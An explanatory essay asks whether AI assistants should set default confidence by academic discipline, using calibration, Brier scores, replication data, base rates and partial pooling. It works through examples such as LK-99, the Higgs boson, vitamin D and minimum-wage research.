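# Should AI assistants hold different default confidence across academic disciplines?

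## What it means for an assistant to be confident in a field's claims

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether the finding of a new psychology experiment is true, and the assistant knows little except that the claim comes from psychology and rests on one paper. It still has to choose how firmly to answer: "yes", "probably", "one experiment suggests so" or "nobody can tell yet". How sure it is at that point is its default confidence. Many readers would expect a firmer answer if the assistant knew equally little about a new physics result, since physics has the better reputation, but people disagree about whether it should give one.

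A single assistant talks with many people, so its habit of doubting psychologists or trusting physicists affects more people than the same habit in a teacher or a journalist. An assistant spreads false findings if it speaks too firmly, and withholds what specialists have taken decades to establish if it hedges on everything. In their published rules, developers ask their assistants to be honest about uncertainty, but such rules do not settle whether a claim's discipline is itself a reason to doubt it.

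### What a hedge can hide

The sentence "the evidence here is uncertain" can stand for three quite different problems.

The assistant may misreport the field. Cancer researchers may know very well what their trials found while the assistant confuses the number of people who developed cancer with the number who died of it. A caveat about the state of medicine would wrongly attribute this error to the field. The assistant can correct it by looking up the trials.

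An assistant may accurately report what specialists have published and still be wrong because the field is wrong. The published finding could be false, perhaps because the sample was small or a contaminant spoiled the measurement. Checking the assistant's answer against the literature will not expose the error, since the literature contains the same error.

A question may also have no single answer. Two historians can agree on every telegram that European governments sent in July 1914 and still disagree about who was mainly to blame for the war, because one gives most weight to the government that took the largest risk and the other to all those that could have stopped the escalation and did not. "60% likely" would be an odd reply, since no future discovery will show whether it was right. An assistant would be more useful if it explained why the historians disagree.

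A field's track record is direct evidence of how likely the field is to be wrong, but it gives no information about how well a particular assistant has learned the field. A model could easily misstate well-supported physics.

### Starting points and settled claims

Default confidence is only a starting point. The assistant should adjust its confidence, sometimes by a lot, once it has read how large a study was, how the researchers designed it and whether anyone has repeated it. Two assistants with very different defaults should reach similar confidence if the evidence is strong and both take it into account. The default therefore matters most when evidence is thin, or when the assistant answers a passing question without looking anything up.

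In every field, some claims are also much better established than others. A single-study claim rests on one paper, while a settled claim has many independent lines of evidence behind it and is accepted by nearly all specialists. Physics and psychology each have both kinds, but their reputations may well come from different sources, since people meet physics in textbooks, which mostly contain settled claims, and psychology in news stories about recent experiments. We learn little about the disciplines by comparing textbook physics with newly reported psychology. A fair comparison would use new papers from both fields or textbooks from both.

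### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration measures how well an assistant's stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out true. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs a contest in predicting which findings will hold up, explains that about 20% of the claims a well-calibrated model scores at 0.2 should replicate, as should about 40% of those it scores at 0.4.

The Brier score measures something broader. Take the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim holds, 0 if it does not), square it, and average over all the claims:

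Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Here are three imaginary assistants judging the same five claims, of which four are true.

| Claim | Outcome | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | True | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | True | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | True | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | False | 80% | 10% | 99% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.16** | **0.01** | **0.20** |

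For assistant A, each true claim adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the false one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.80, which divided by the five claims gives a score of 0.16. An assistant that always said 50% would score 0.25 on any set of claims. Assistant C does better than that, but a single confident mistake accounts for nearly all of its score.

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated because it gave each of five claims an 80% chance of being true, and four of them held. Assistant B is slightly off because every claim it put at 90% held, but it scores far better because it distinguished the false claim from the true ones. The Center for Open Science divides the Brier score into calibration, resolution (whether the predictions rise and fall with the outcomes) and uncertainty, which grows as the share of true claims approaches one half and the task gets harder. Assistant A has no resolution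 because it gave every claim the same probability.

An assistant that gave every claim in a discipline the discipline's base rate, the share of its claims that hold, would behave like assistant A. It would be well calibrated but unable to tell a good paper from a bad one. If the base rate is b, its Brier score is b × (1 − b). That is 0.16 when 80% of claims hold and 0.25 when half do, which is no better than always saying 50%.

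Five claims are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge an assistant. Even if each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, exactly four of the five would be true only about 41% of the time. A real test needs hundreds of claims. It also needs known outcomes, so neither measure applies to an answer about who was mainly to blame for a war.

### Replication, reproducibility and robustness

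Someone has to decide whether a claim turned out to be true. Suppose a survey of 500 adults finds that people who sleep less eat more sugar. For research claims like this, the usual proxy for truth is whether the result holds up when researchers check it again, and they have separate terms for different kinds of check.

A published result is reproducible if another researcher can get the same numbers by running the original analysis on the original data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues point out in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* that coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping can all prevent this. They counted a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and as approximately reproduced if the statistics came within 15% of the originals and any p-value within 0.05.

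Robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses. For example, a researcher studying the link between sleep and sugar might adjust for age or leave out shift workers. If the link appears in some of these analyses but not others, the finding depends on the choice of analysis.

Replication means testing the same claim again with new or independent data, for example by surveying 500 other adults or using an existing data set that the first team never used. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) stresses that no replication is exact, and gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed participants material about President Obama. A team repeating the study today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of whatever country the new participants live in. The right choice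 depends on which feature of the original was supposed to matter, and the two teams often argue about that when their results differ.

None of the three guarantees that a claim is true. Other researchers can reproduce a calculation exactly even if its data come from a badly worded survey. A result can also replicate in many laboratories while the claim built on it is false, as happened with the first test claim below.

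### Seven test claims

The seven claims in the table come from five disciplines and range from settled to refuted.

| Claim | Field | Evidence as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LK-99 superconducts at room temperature (2023 report) | Physics | Refuted; an impurity explains the readings |
| The Higgs boson exists | Physics | Settled |
| Vitamin D supplements prevent cancer | Medicine | Large trials find no fewer cases; cancer deaths may fall modestly |
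| Modest minimum-wage rises cost jobs | Economics | Typical estimates are small; economists dispute how small |
| The Stroop effect | Psychology | Settled |
| A new experiment that nobody has repeated | Psychology | One positive result |
| Germany bore the main responsibility for the First World War | History | Rich documents; historians divided on how to apportion blame |

In July 2023, Lee and colleagues reported in two papers that LK-99, a lead compound containing some copper, superconducts at ordinary pressure up to 127 °C. Superconductors carry current with no resistance and expel magnetic fields, and the known ones work only in deep cold or under enormous pressure. Because both papers came from one team, the report was in effect a single-study claim. The next month, *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offered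 another explanation. LK-99 samples contained copper sulfide, which changes its crystal structure at around 385 K (112 °C). Measured alone, copper sulfide lost more than 99.9% of its resistivity over about four degrees of cooling, which on a graph looks much like the onset of superconductivity. Mixtures of LK-99 and copper sulfide also showed a sharp drop, but their resistance never reached zero.

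*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) reports that a sample made with the published recipe gave the same odd electrical and magnetic readings that Lee and colleagues had seen. A sample without copper sulfide was a strong insulator and showed none of these anomalies. The claim of superconductivity therefore failed even though the observations behind it replicated. Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) state in *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases* that numerous replication attempts refuted superconductivity in LK-99.

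The Higgs boson is about as secure as a recent discovery can be. Theorists predicted it in 1964 as part of the account of how other elementary particles get their mass. In 2012 two separate teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced that they had found it with different detectors, and later data on how it decays have agreed with the prediction.

Better evidence overturned the plausible belief that vitamin D helps prevent cancer. According to the US National Cancer Institute, a large body of epidemiological research had linked higher vitamin D levels in the blood with a lower risk of cancer. But body weight and time spent in the sun also affect those levels, so a low reading may be a sign of poor health rather than a cause of it. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning the supplement by chance. Keum, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Vitamin D supplementation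 and total cancer incidence and mortality*, pooled 12 such trials and found a relative risk of developing cancer of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.03), where 1 means no difference. *The effect of vitamin D supplementation on cancer incidence* (2025) reports that in D-Health, a trial in Australians aged 60 to 85, 1,336 of 10,660 people on vitamin D developed cancer, compared with 1,304 of 10,648 on placebo.

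Keum and colleagues did find 13% fewer cancer deaths in trials of daily vitamin D, but no such reduction with large, infrequent doses. Dalamaga, Emfietzoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Vitamin D and Health Outcomes*, add genetic studies to the trials and likewise reach different conclusions for cancer cases and cancer deaths: vitamin D has no demonstrated causal role in preventing cancer, but supplements may modestly reduce deaths from it, particularly in people who lack the vitamin. An assistant that treats cases and deaths as one outcome will be wrong whether it says vitamin D helps or doesn't.

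Economists differ even over how to summarise their own literature on minimum wages. Many express the effect as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in affected workers' employment for each 1% that the minimum wage adds to their pay. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, report a median of −0.13 across 72 published studies. At that elasticity, a minimum wage rise that lifted these workers' pay by 10% would reduce their employment by about 1.3%. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, surveyed US studies and found "a clear preponderance of negative estimates", with stronger evidence for teenagers and the less educated. The two summaries are compatible as far as they go, since −0.13 is negative, but Dube and Zipperer emphasise the size of the effect while Neumark and Shirley emphasise its direction.

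Economists do disagree about how much minimum wage increases reduce employment, though, and much of the dispute concerns robustness. Dube, in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, compares US states and finds that the largest increases brought restaurant workers larger pay gains with no sign of a worse effect on employment. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, re-examine two prominent publications that found little or no job loss, asking what their statistical designs actually imply. Typical estimates of the loss are small, and specialists still argue over whether it is close to zero.

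Some claims in psychology deserve much more confidence than others. In the Stroop effect, which John Ridley Stroop described in 1935, people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. Psychologists still argue about the mechanism, but the effect is reliable enough to use as a classroom demonstration. A new positive finding is much less likely to replicate, given that about half the papers tested in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* did.

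The claim about Germany is different. Nobody seriously disputes that Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support in early July 1914. Fritz Fischer used evidence like this to place the heaviest responsibility on Germany's leaders, in a 1961 book that split German historians. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread the responsibility across several governments. More documents might narrow the disagreement, but part of it is about what "main responsibility" means.

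The five fields usually rank by reputation in the order physics, medicine, economics, psychology, history. The Higgs boson, the unrepeated experiment and the war fit that order well enough. LK-99 and the Stroop effect do not, because an assistant going by the field's name alone would have trusted the physics claim over the psychology claim and been wrong. Vitamin D is a less obvious exception. Medicine has strong evidence that the claim is false, so the more an assistant trusts the field, the more confidently it should reject the claim.

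A claim's field may still be informative despite these examples. LK-99 and the Stroop effect differ in how well established they are as well as in discipline, and a default is a judgment about many claims, so a few striking exceptions cannot refute it. The examples leave open whether knowing the field adds any information once the assistant knows what kind of claim it is assessing. There are three positions on this question.

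On the field-based view, default confidence should start from the field's track record. On the claim-based view, confidence should depend only on the evidence for the claim, whatever the field. On the standards-based view, an assistant should report each discipline's claims by that discipline's own standards rather than on a common scale.

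## The case for starting from a field's track record

A doctor who has not yet examined a patient still knows which illnesses are common. Defenders of the field-based view want an assistant to start the same way, from how often similar claims in the field have held up. Prestige would not count, so a famous field with a poor record would get low default confidence. A low default need not be an insult, because careful researchers in two fields can use the same methods and still publish very different shares of false results.

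### How many significant results are true

Suppose the researchers in a field test 1,000 hypotheses, such as "this drug lowers blood pressure", and publish the statistically significant results. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. How many of the published results are true depends on three numbers:

- The prior is the share of the tested hypotheses that are true.
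- Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists.
- The false-positive rate is the chance that a study reports an effect that does not exist.

True hypotheses produce significant results at a rate of power × prior, and false ones at a rate of false-positive rate × (1 − prior). So among all significant results:

Share true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

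Two hypothetical fields both run studies with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Half of the hypotheses are true in the first field and a tenth in the second. In the last row, the second field also runs smaller studies, with 35% power.

| | True hypotheses out of 1,000 | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First field | 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| Second field | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
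| Second field, 35% power | 100 | 35 | 45 | 44% |

The researchers in the second field had fewer true hypotheses to find, so false positives make up more of what they publish, even though nobody cheated or miscalculated.

Larger studies would raise the second field's share of true positives from 64% to at most 69%, because even with perfect power it would produce 45 false positives alongside 100 true ones. A stricter threshold that cut its false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise the share to about 95%. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) illustrates the effect of a stricter threshold with two kinds of genetic research. Candidate-gene studies tested genes that researchers had picked in advance, at the usual 5% threshold, and Pollanen estimates that 17% of their positive findings were true. Genome-wide studies scan for variants across the whole genome, where perhaps one in 100,000 is relevant,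 but they use a threshold of 5 in 100 million, and Pollanen estimates that 99.4% of their positive findings are true. A field can therefore deserve high default confidence even if nearly all its hypotheses are false.

The share of findings that are true also differs from the share that replicate, because a replication can miss a real effect. Pollanen uses the bottom row of the table to roughly describe psychology before its recent reforms and assumes that replications have 75% power. The expected replication rate is then 0.44 × 0.75 + 0.56 × 0.05, or about 36%, which is what a large psychology project found in 2015. An assistant that took 36% as the share of true findings would be too pessimistic.

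The match with the 2015 result is weaker support than it looks, because other inputs fit about as well. A prior of 15% with 25% power gives 38%. Researchers can estimate power from published studies, as Szucs and Ioannidis (2017) did for 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*. Their 2021 correction gives a median power of 12% for small effects, 46% for medium ones and 78% for large ones. Nobody can observe the prior this way. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* proposes a prior of 5% to 20% for psychology, but infers it from the replication rate, so the figure cannot independently explain that rate.

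### Ioannidis on false findings

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made the formula famous. John Ioannidis, a medical researcher, wrote the prior as odds, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, and called this ratio "characteristic of the field". He also added a term for bias, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. If that share is 10%, the first field in the table drops from 94% to 85% and the second from 64% to 39%. Bias lowers the second field's figure more because that field tests many more false hypotheses that can be reported as findings.

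Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true in fields with small studies, small effects, many loosely selected hypotheses, flexible methods, strong financial or personal interests, or many competing teams. The number of teams matters because each additional test of a false hypothesis is another chance for a false positive. If ten teams independently test the same false hypothesis at the 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets a positive result, and that team's paper may be the one most people read.

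These conditions can differ widely within medicine. In Ioannidis's examples, a positive result from a well-run, adequately powered randomised trial is true about 85% of the time, if the treatment had an even chance of working before the trial. For small early-phase trials, the figure is about 25% or less. For exploratory epidemiology, which searches health records and surveys for possible causes of disease, it is about 20% even with good power, if one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false.

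Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular because, in their view, the model gives studies so little evidential weight that even good ones can barely shift the prior. Ioannidis replied the same year that the probability of a finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% across his examples. For default confidence, this range matters more than whether most findings are false, because an assistant can benefit from knowing which kinds of findings are false much more often than others.

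Other critics object that the formula is too simple. It treats every hypothesis as either true or false, although many real effects are just very small. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this assumption. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) adds that power cannot be the same for every hypothesis, even within one field. This variation in power is a less serious problem for a default than for a verdict on a single paper, because the share of a field's positive findings that are true depends on the average power across its true hypotheses, not on how power varies around that average.

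### Bird and the base-rate fallacy

The share of positive findings that are true depends partly on how many of the tested hypotheses are true, so a 5% false-positive rate does not make 95% of positive findings true. Bird (2021), in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, compares this mistake with ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a medical test, an example of the base-rate fallacy. In a well-known experiment, researchers told Harvard medical students that a disease affects one person in 1,000 and that a test for it is 95% accurate. Almost half of the students said that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill. The right answer is under 2%, because among 1,000 people the test will flag about 50 healthy ones along with the one who is ill.

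Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science, thinks that much of the alarm about failed replications comes from the same fallacy. He imagines a Professor S, who works in a new and difficult area where only 10% of her hypotheses are true. Her tests are 95% accurate for both true and false hypotheses, far better than in most real studies, but only 68% of her positive findings are true. When colleagues retest these findings and about a third fail, she may look careless even though she did everything right.

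According to Bird, some fields have better hypotheses than others mainly because they have better-supported theories to draw on. The Higgs boson was the last unconfirmed part of the standard model of particle physics, which already had very strong experimental support, so most physicists expected to find it. Bird contrasts this with bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug that targets plaques in the brain and went through two major trials in 2012. Researchers disagreed about how far these plaques cause the disease, and even if they do, clearing them would not necessarily help patients.

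Social psychologists have even less theory and often work from analogies. For example, one team tested whether people become more creative when they literally sit outside a box. False findings can lead to more false hypotheses. A study claiming that expansive "power poses" change hormone levels and willingness to take risks drew on an earlier finding, which later failed to replicate, that smiling makes people enjoy things more.

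Physicists also test ideas that are unlikely to be true. They search huge data sets for unexpected bumps, and several bumps at Fermilab's Tevatron collider disappeared as more data came in. To guard against this, particle physicists announce a discovery only at "five sigma", a threshold that a false hypothesis would pass about once in 3 million tests. This rule is much of the reason particle physics deserves trust, so branches of physics that work without it don't automatically deserve the same trust.

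Bird accepts that small samples, selective publication and questionable practices also contribute to failed replications. In *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, Autzen (2022) replies that Bird's argument for low priors is incomplete and that a simple base-rate model misses some of the methodological lessons of the crisis. Reformers need to know who is right, because better research practices would not fix a shortage of true hypotheses. An assistant can set its default confidence without resolving the dispute, since a finding is equally unreliable either way. But it should be careful how it explains that default, because a field's findings may often fail to replicate even if its researchers are not careless.

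### The hierarchy of the sciences

Philosophers ranked the sciences long before anyone measured replication rates. In the 1830s the French philosopher Auguste Comte put astronomy first, followed by physics, chemistry, biology, and what he later named sociology. He ordered them from simple and general to complex, and thought the simpler sciences had matured earlier and reached more precise knowledge. He placed sociology last but considered it the ultimate goal of all research.

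Later writers turned the ranking into a contrast between "hard" sciences, where data and theory largely settle disputes, and "soft" ones, where prestige, politics and taste have more influence. The evidence for this contrast is mixed. *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) cites research showing that physicists agree no more than sociologists do when they assess colleagues and grant proposals. Some sociologists of science hold that the disciplines differ much less in their new research than in their textbooks. If they are right, the hierarchy is a poor guide to claims from new research, where an assistant most needs a default.

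Daniele Fanelli therefore looked at new research. He searched 10,837 journals for papers that reported testing a hypothesis and drew a random sample of up to about 150 for most disciplines. He counted a paper as positive if it reported full or partial support for its hypothesis. He expected more positive results in softer fields, on the theory that researchers there have more freedom to find what they hope for.

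Of the 2,434 papers, 84% had positive results. The share was lowest in space science, at 70.2%, and highest in psychology and psychiatry, at 91.5%. Adjusted for papers that tested several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were about five times as high in psychology and psychiatry, and in economics and business, as in space science. The difference in shares is smaller than that ratio suggests, because odds rise steeply as a share nears 100%. The social sciences as a whole had about 2.3 times the odds of the physical sciences, with biology in between.

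The order has exceptions. Physics and chemistry had more positive results than general social science, and applied disciplines such as engineering and clinical medicine showed no significant trend. Discipline and the other variables in Fanelli's models explained at most about 5% of the variation between papers. Fanelli classified the papers himself, knowing each one's field, although an assistant with only brief instructions agreed with him on 18 of 20 papers.

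More fundamentally, the share of positive papers does not measure how many of them are true. In the earlier example, the first field gets significant results from 42.5% of its tests and the second from 12.5%. With 80% power, no field could get above 80%, even if every hypothesis were true. So if psychologists tested hypotheses with typical power and published everything, 91.5% of their papers could not be positive. Some negative results must go unpublished, or researchers must have enough freedom in their analyses or wording to turn them into support.

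Fanelli could not separate these explanations. He allowed that researchers in softer fields might test hypotheses that are more often true, because they rely on more personal observation before a formal test. That is the opposite of Bird's account, and the positive share alone is not enough to choose between them. The share also changes over time. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* reports that a later count by Fanelli showed it rising from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007, and rising faster in the social sciences. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, still called the hierarchy "unproven". Fanelli's results give some reason to expect that fields differ, but an assistant would need data on which findings hold up to know how much to trust each field.

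### Setting a default from limited data

Replication data are scarce. If nine out of ten tested claims from a field replicated, setting the field's default confidence at 90% would be rash, but giving every field the same default would ignore those results. Statisticians use a compromise called partial pooling, which moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the group is small.

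A tutorial from Stan, a programming language for statistical models, explains the idea with baseball. Early in the 1970 season, Roberto Clemente got hits in 18 of his first 45 attempts, or 40%. The 18 players in the data averaged about 27%. Clemente was probably better than average, but hardly any batter keeps up 40% for a whole season, so a sensible forecast lies between the two figures.

The table shows three invented fields. Suppose half of all tested claims across the sciences hold, and this overall rate carries as much weight as 20 tested claims from the field itself. For a field where 9 of 10 claims held, the default confidence is (9 + 10) / (10 + 20), or 63%. The last two columns show how the default changes with evidence about the particular claim. Moderate evidence is three times as likely for claims that hold as for claims that fail, which might be true of a large sample combined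 with an analysis plan published in advance. Strong evidence, such as several independent replications, is 100 times as likely for claims that hold.

| Field's record | Raw rate | Default | After moderate evidence | After strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 held | 90% | 63% | 84% | 99.4% |
| 180 of 200 held | 90% | 86% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 2 of 10 held | 20% | 40% | 67% | 98.5% |

The calculation multiplies odds. A default of 63% is odds of 19 to 11, and moderate evidence triples them to 57 to 11, or 84%. The defaults in the table are up to 46 points apart, but strong evidence brings all three fields to within about a point of one another. This is the best answer to the worry that a low default will make an assistant distrust a field's good work.

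The weight of 20 claims should also come from data. The more similar the fields' records are, the more weight the overall rate deserves. The assistant must also avoid counting the same fault twice. Suppose a field has a poor record mainly because its studies are small. An assistant that lowers its confidence for the field, and then lowers it again by the full amount because a particular study is small, will be too sceptical.

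Medical statisticians already set defaults in a similar way. In *Bayesian Model-Averaged Meta-Analysis in Medicine*, Bartoš, Gronau and colleagues (2021) used half of a large database of medical reviews to estimate what size of treatment effect to expect, then tested those expectations on the other half. They proposed starting points for medicine as a whole and for 46 of its subdisciplines. Expectations based on past reviews generally predicted results slightly better than generic ones. The median analysis in the database combined only three studies, so the choice of starting point can matter a good deal.

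*Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses* (2023) uses a hierarchical model, the standard tool for partial pooling, to estimate starting points for individual medical topics. One of its data sets has 640 comparisons for common mental disorders but only 14 for back and neck problems, so the estimate for back and neck problems relies much more on data from the rest of medicine. These priors concern the size of treatment effects rather than whether a published claim is true, but thin data poses the same problem for both.

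### Which group does a claim belong to?

A new study might report that people walk more slowly after reading words about old age. Theیclaim would belong to psychology, to social psychology, and to research on priming, the idea that small cues influence behaviour without people noticing, and each of these groups has its own track record. *Statistical Assumptions and Reproducibility in Psychology* reports that 22 of 42 cognitive studies in the 2015 project replicated, but only 10 of 45 social ones. A single default for "psychology" would therefore have been too low for the first group and too high for the second. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the reference-class problem.

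Critics can fairly say that a field's track record is not a single number. In a mixed field, the average chance that a hypothesis is true can even give the wrong average reliability for findings. If every hypothesis in a field has a 10% chance of being true, then with 80% power and the usual significance threshold, 64% of positive findings are true. Pollanen shows that if half the hypotheses have a 2% chance and the other half 18%, the average chance is still 10%, but the average reliability of findings across the two halves is only about 51%.

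When the groups are nested, partial pooling is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a single correct level. The assistant can start from the record of priming studies, pull its estimate towards the record of social psychology if few replications of priming studies exist, and pull that in turn towards the record of psychology as a whole. The narrower record gains weight as data accumulate.

Overlapping groups are harder because neither contains the other, and there may be no earlier studies that belong to both. For example, the new study might be both a priming study, which counts against it, and a large study with a published analysis plan, which counts in its favour. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, concede that statistics cannot determine the one right probability for a single case like this. They argue that the problem shrinks for anyone who makes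 many predictions, as an assistant does.

Their method checks the predictions against every group for which there are enough data. Suppose an assistant gives every claim a 60% chance of holding up, but only 40% hold up in social psychology, which supplies a quarter of the claims. Lowering its predictions for that group by 20 points reduces its overall Brier score by 0.2² × 0.25, or 0.01. It can then check other groups, such as large studies and priming studies, and correct each one whose average is off. Every correction lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. At that point the predictions are right on average, within a small margin, for all the groups at once.

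The same approach can settle disputes between two assistants. If they often disagree, someone can collect the claims that one assistant considers more probable than the other does and check how many are true. At least one assistant's average probability for those claims must be wrong, and correcting it brings the two closer together.

This is a good reply in principle, but it needs a lot of data. In one example, Roth and Tolbert estimate that it would take up to about 34,000 cases to make two fairly accurate models agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of predictions. Hospitals have that many patients, but replication teams have tested far fewer claims. For now, an assistant could check broad groups such as social psychology or large trials but would have to guess about narrow ones.

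Opponents of the field-based view also face a version of the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that it arises for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probability as a person's degree of belief. Someone who ignores the field and judges a study by its sample size and design still has to decide which past studies it resembles. But Roth and Tolbert's method also weakens the case for treating disciplines specially. The method uses a discipline as one group among many, and keeps adjusting for it only if the method's predictions would otherwise be off.

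Among the test claims, the field-based view helps most with the unrepeated psychology experiment. An assistant would start at around even odds, or lower if similar experiments have replicated poorly. It would have given LK-99 too much credit if it had classed it as a physics claim, but much less if it had classed it as another announcement of a room-temperature superconductor, since earlier ones had not held up. The Higgs boson and the Stroop effect are settled and no longer need a default. On vitamin D, the poor record of observational research on nutrition would have been a good reason for caution before the large trials, but the trials now count for far more. A default can help an assistant decide how much weight to give one new minimum-wage study, but it can't help resolve a dispute over methods that runs through dozens of them. The view doesn't help with Germany's responsibility for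 the First World War, since there is no record of how often such judgments turn out to be true.

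## The case for judging each claim on its own evidence

When a psychology experiment is unreliable, the cause is something like a small sample, a noisy measurement, or a habit of trying several analyses and reporting the best one. Any of these would make a physics experiment unreliable too. Defenders of the claim-based view want an assistant to look for these causes directly. They can accept that some fields publish more false findings than others and still think that knowing a paper's field is a poor substitute for reading it.

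### What the field's name adds

People with tobacco-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than other people, but the stains add nothing to a doctor's forecast once she knows how much the patient has smoked. Philosophers say that smoking "screens off" the stains. On the claim-based view, a discipline's name is like the stains. It predicts reliability only because it tends to go along with certain designs, sample sizes and incentives, so an assistant that already knows these should reach the same probability with or without the name:

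P(true | evidence, field) = P(true | evidence)

Whether the equation holds depends on what counts as evidence. The usual list includes the study's design, its sample size, whether independent researchers have confirmed the result, and what the original researchers stood to gain from it. It should also include how likely the hypothesis was before the study. Suppose two studies match on every item on the usual list, but one tests a hypothesis with an even chance of being true and the other tests an unlikely one. By the formula for the share of significant results that are true, the first result would deserve 94% confidence and the second 64%.

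A careful defender therefore also considers how plausible the hypothesis was before the study, which is still a fact about the claim. Within particle physics, for example, the Higgs boson was more plausible than the particles suggested by short-lived bumps in the Tevatron's data, because a well-tested theory had predicted it.

Critics can answer that judging a claim's plausibility still means considering its field, since the obvious way to assess a new priming hypothesis is to check how earlier ones fared. They are partly right, but the useful comparison is with hypotheses that have similar theoretical support, and those may come from more than one discipline.

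### How a second study closes the gap

Suppose independent teams repeat all the positive studies from the two hypothetical fields, again with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. In the second field, 64 of the 80 true findings and about 2 of the 45 false ones would come out positive again, so 96.6% of the findings that were positive both times would be true.

| Evidence | First field | Second field | Gap |
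|---|---|---|---|
| One positive study | 94% | 64% | 30 points |
| A second study, also positive | 99.6% | 96.6% | 3 points |
| A second study, negative | 77% | 27% | 50 points |

A successful replication multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16 (0.80 divided by 0.05), whichever field the claim comes from. One such study removes nine-tenths of the difference between the fields. This strongly supports the claim-based view, because it suggests an assistant would do better to search for a second study than to refine its opinion of the discipline.

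The last row supports the view less well. A study with 80% power misses a fifth of real effects, so one failed replication doesn't settle whether a claim is true, and an assistant has to rely on how likely the claim was to begin with. Those probabilities end up differing more between fields than they did at the start. Mixed results are common in research, so a claim's initial probability will often matter even after someone has repeated the study.

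### Unread evidence and hidden practices

Evidence for a claim can make the field irrelevant only if the assistant has that evidence, and a headline that someone pastes in may not include the sample size. An assistant that knows only the headline would be right to consider the field, just as a doctor who couldn't ask about smoking would be right to check the patient's fingers for tobacco stains. Defenders of the claim-based view can reply that the assistant should look up the paper. That is good advice when the answer matters, though some papers are hard to obtain and many questions don't justify the search.

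Hidden practices are a harder problem, because reading the paper doesn't reveal them. Two papers could look the same to a reader, testing equally unlikely hypotheses, each with a one in ten chance of being true, and reporting the same design and sample size. But one might come from a field where researchers publish every result and stick to analyses they planned in advance, and the other from a field where researchers turn a tenth of their otherwise negative analyses into positive ones. As in the earlier example of bias, this lowers the share of positive findings that are true from 64% to 39%.

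A second positive study would also help less here. If the second team had the same habits as the first, its result would not be fully independent, and it would raise the figure from 39% to only 78%, compared with 96.6% after an honest replication in the cleaner field.

Fanelli and Glänzel note that large comparisons across disciplines have repeatedly found more publication bias in softer fields, at least outside applied research. An assistant can therefore use a paper's discipline to help judge how much work the published literature leaves out. This information becomes less useful as research grows more open. Some journals now accept papers based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results, and an assistant can check whether a paper went through that process. How much the discipline still adds after such checks is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how well people and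 machines can identify sound claims.

### Cole on the core and the frontier

In 1983 the American sociologist Stephen Cole published *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?*, which challenged the usual ranking of disciplines. He divided each science into a core, the few theories that nearly all its researchers accept and that undergraduates learn from textbooks, and a research frontier, where researchers are still producing new claims. He agreed that physics has a larger and firmer core than sociology, but he found about as little agreement at the frontier of physics as at the frontier of sociology. According to *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016), Cole compared how researchers rated and cited one another's new work, along with several other characteristics, and found few differences between disciplines at opposite ends of the ranking.

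In 1981, Cole and two colleagues reported an experiment with research grants. They took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had recently decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and sent them to new reviewers. Half had won funding. Decisions based on the new ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the original ones, compared with half for coin tosses. The correlation between the old and new average ratings was 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.62 in solid-state physics and 0.66 in economics, so the economists agreed with one another at least as well as the physicists did.

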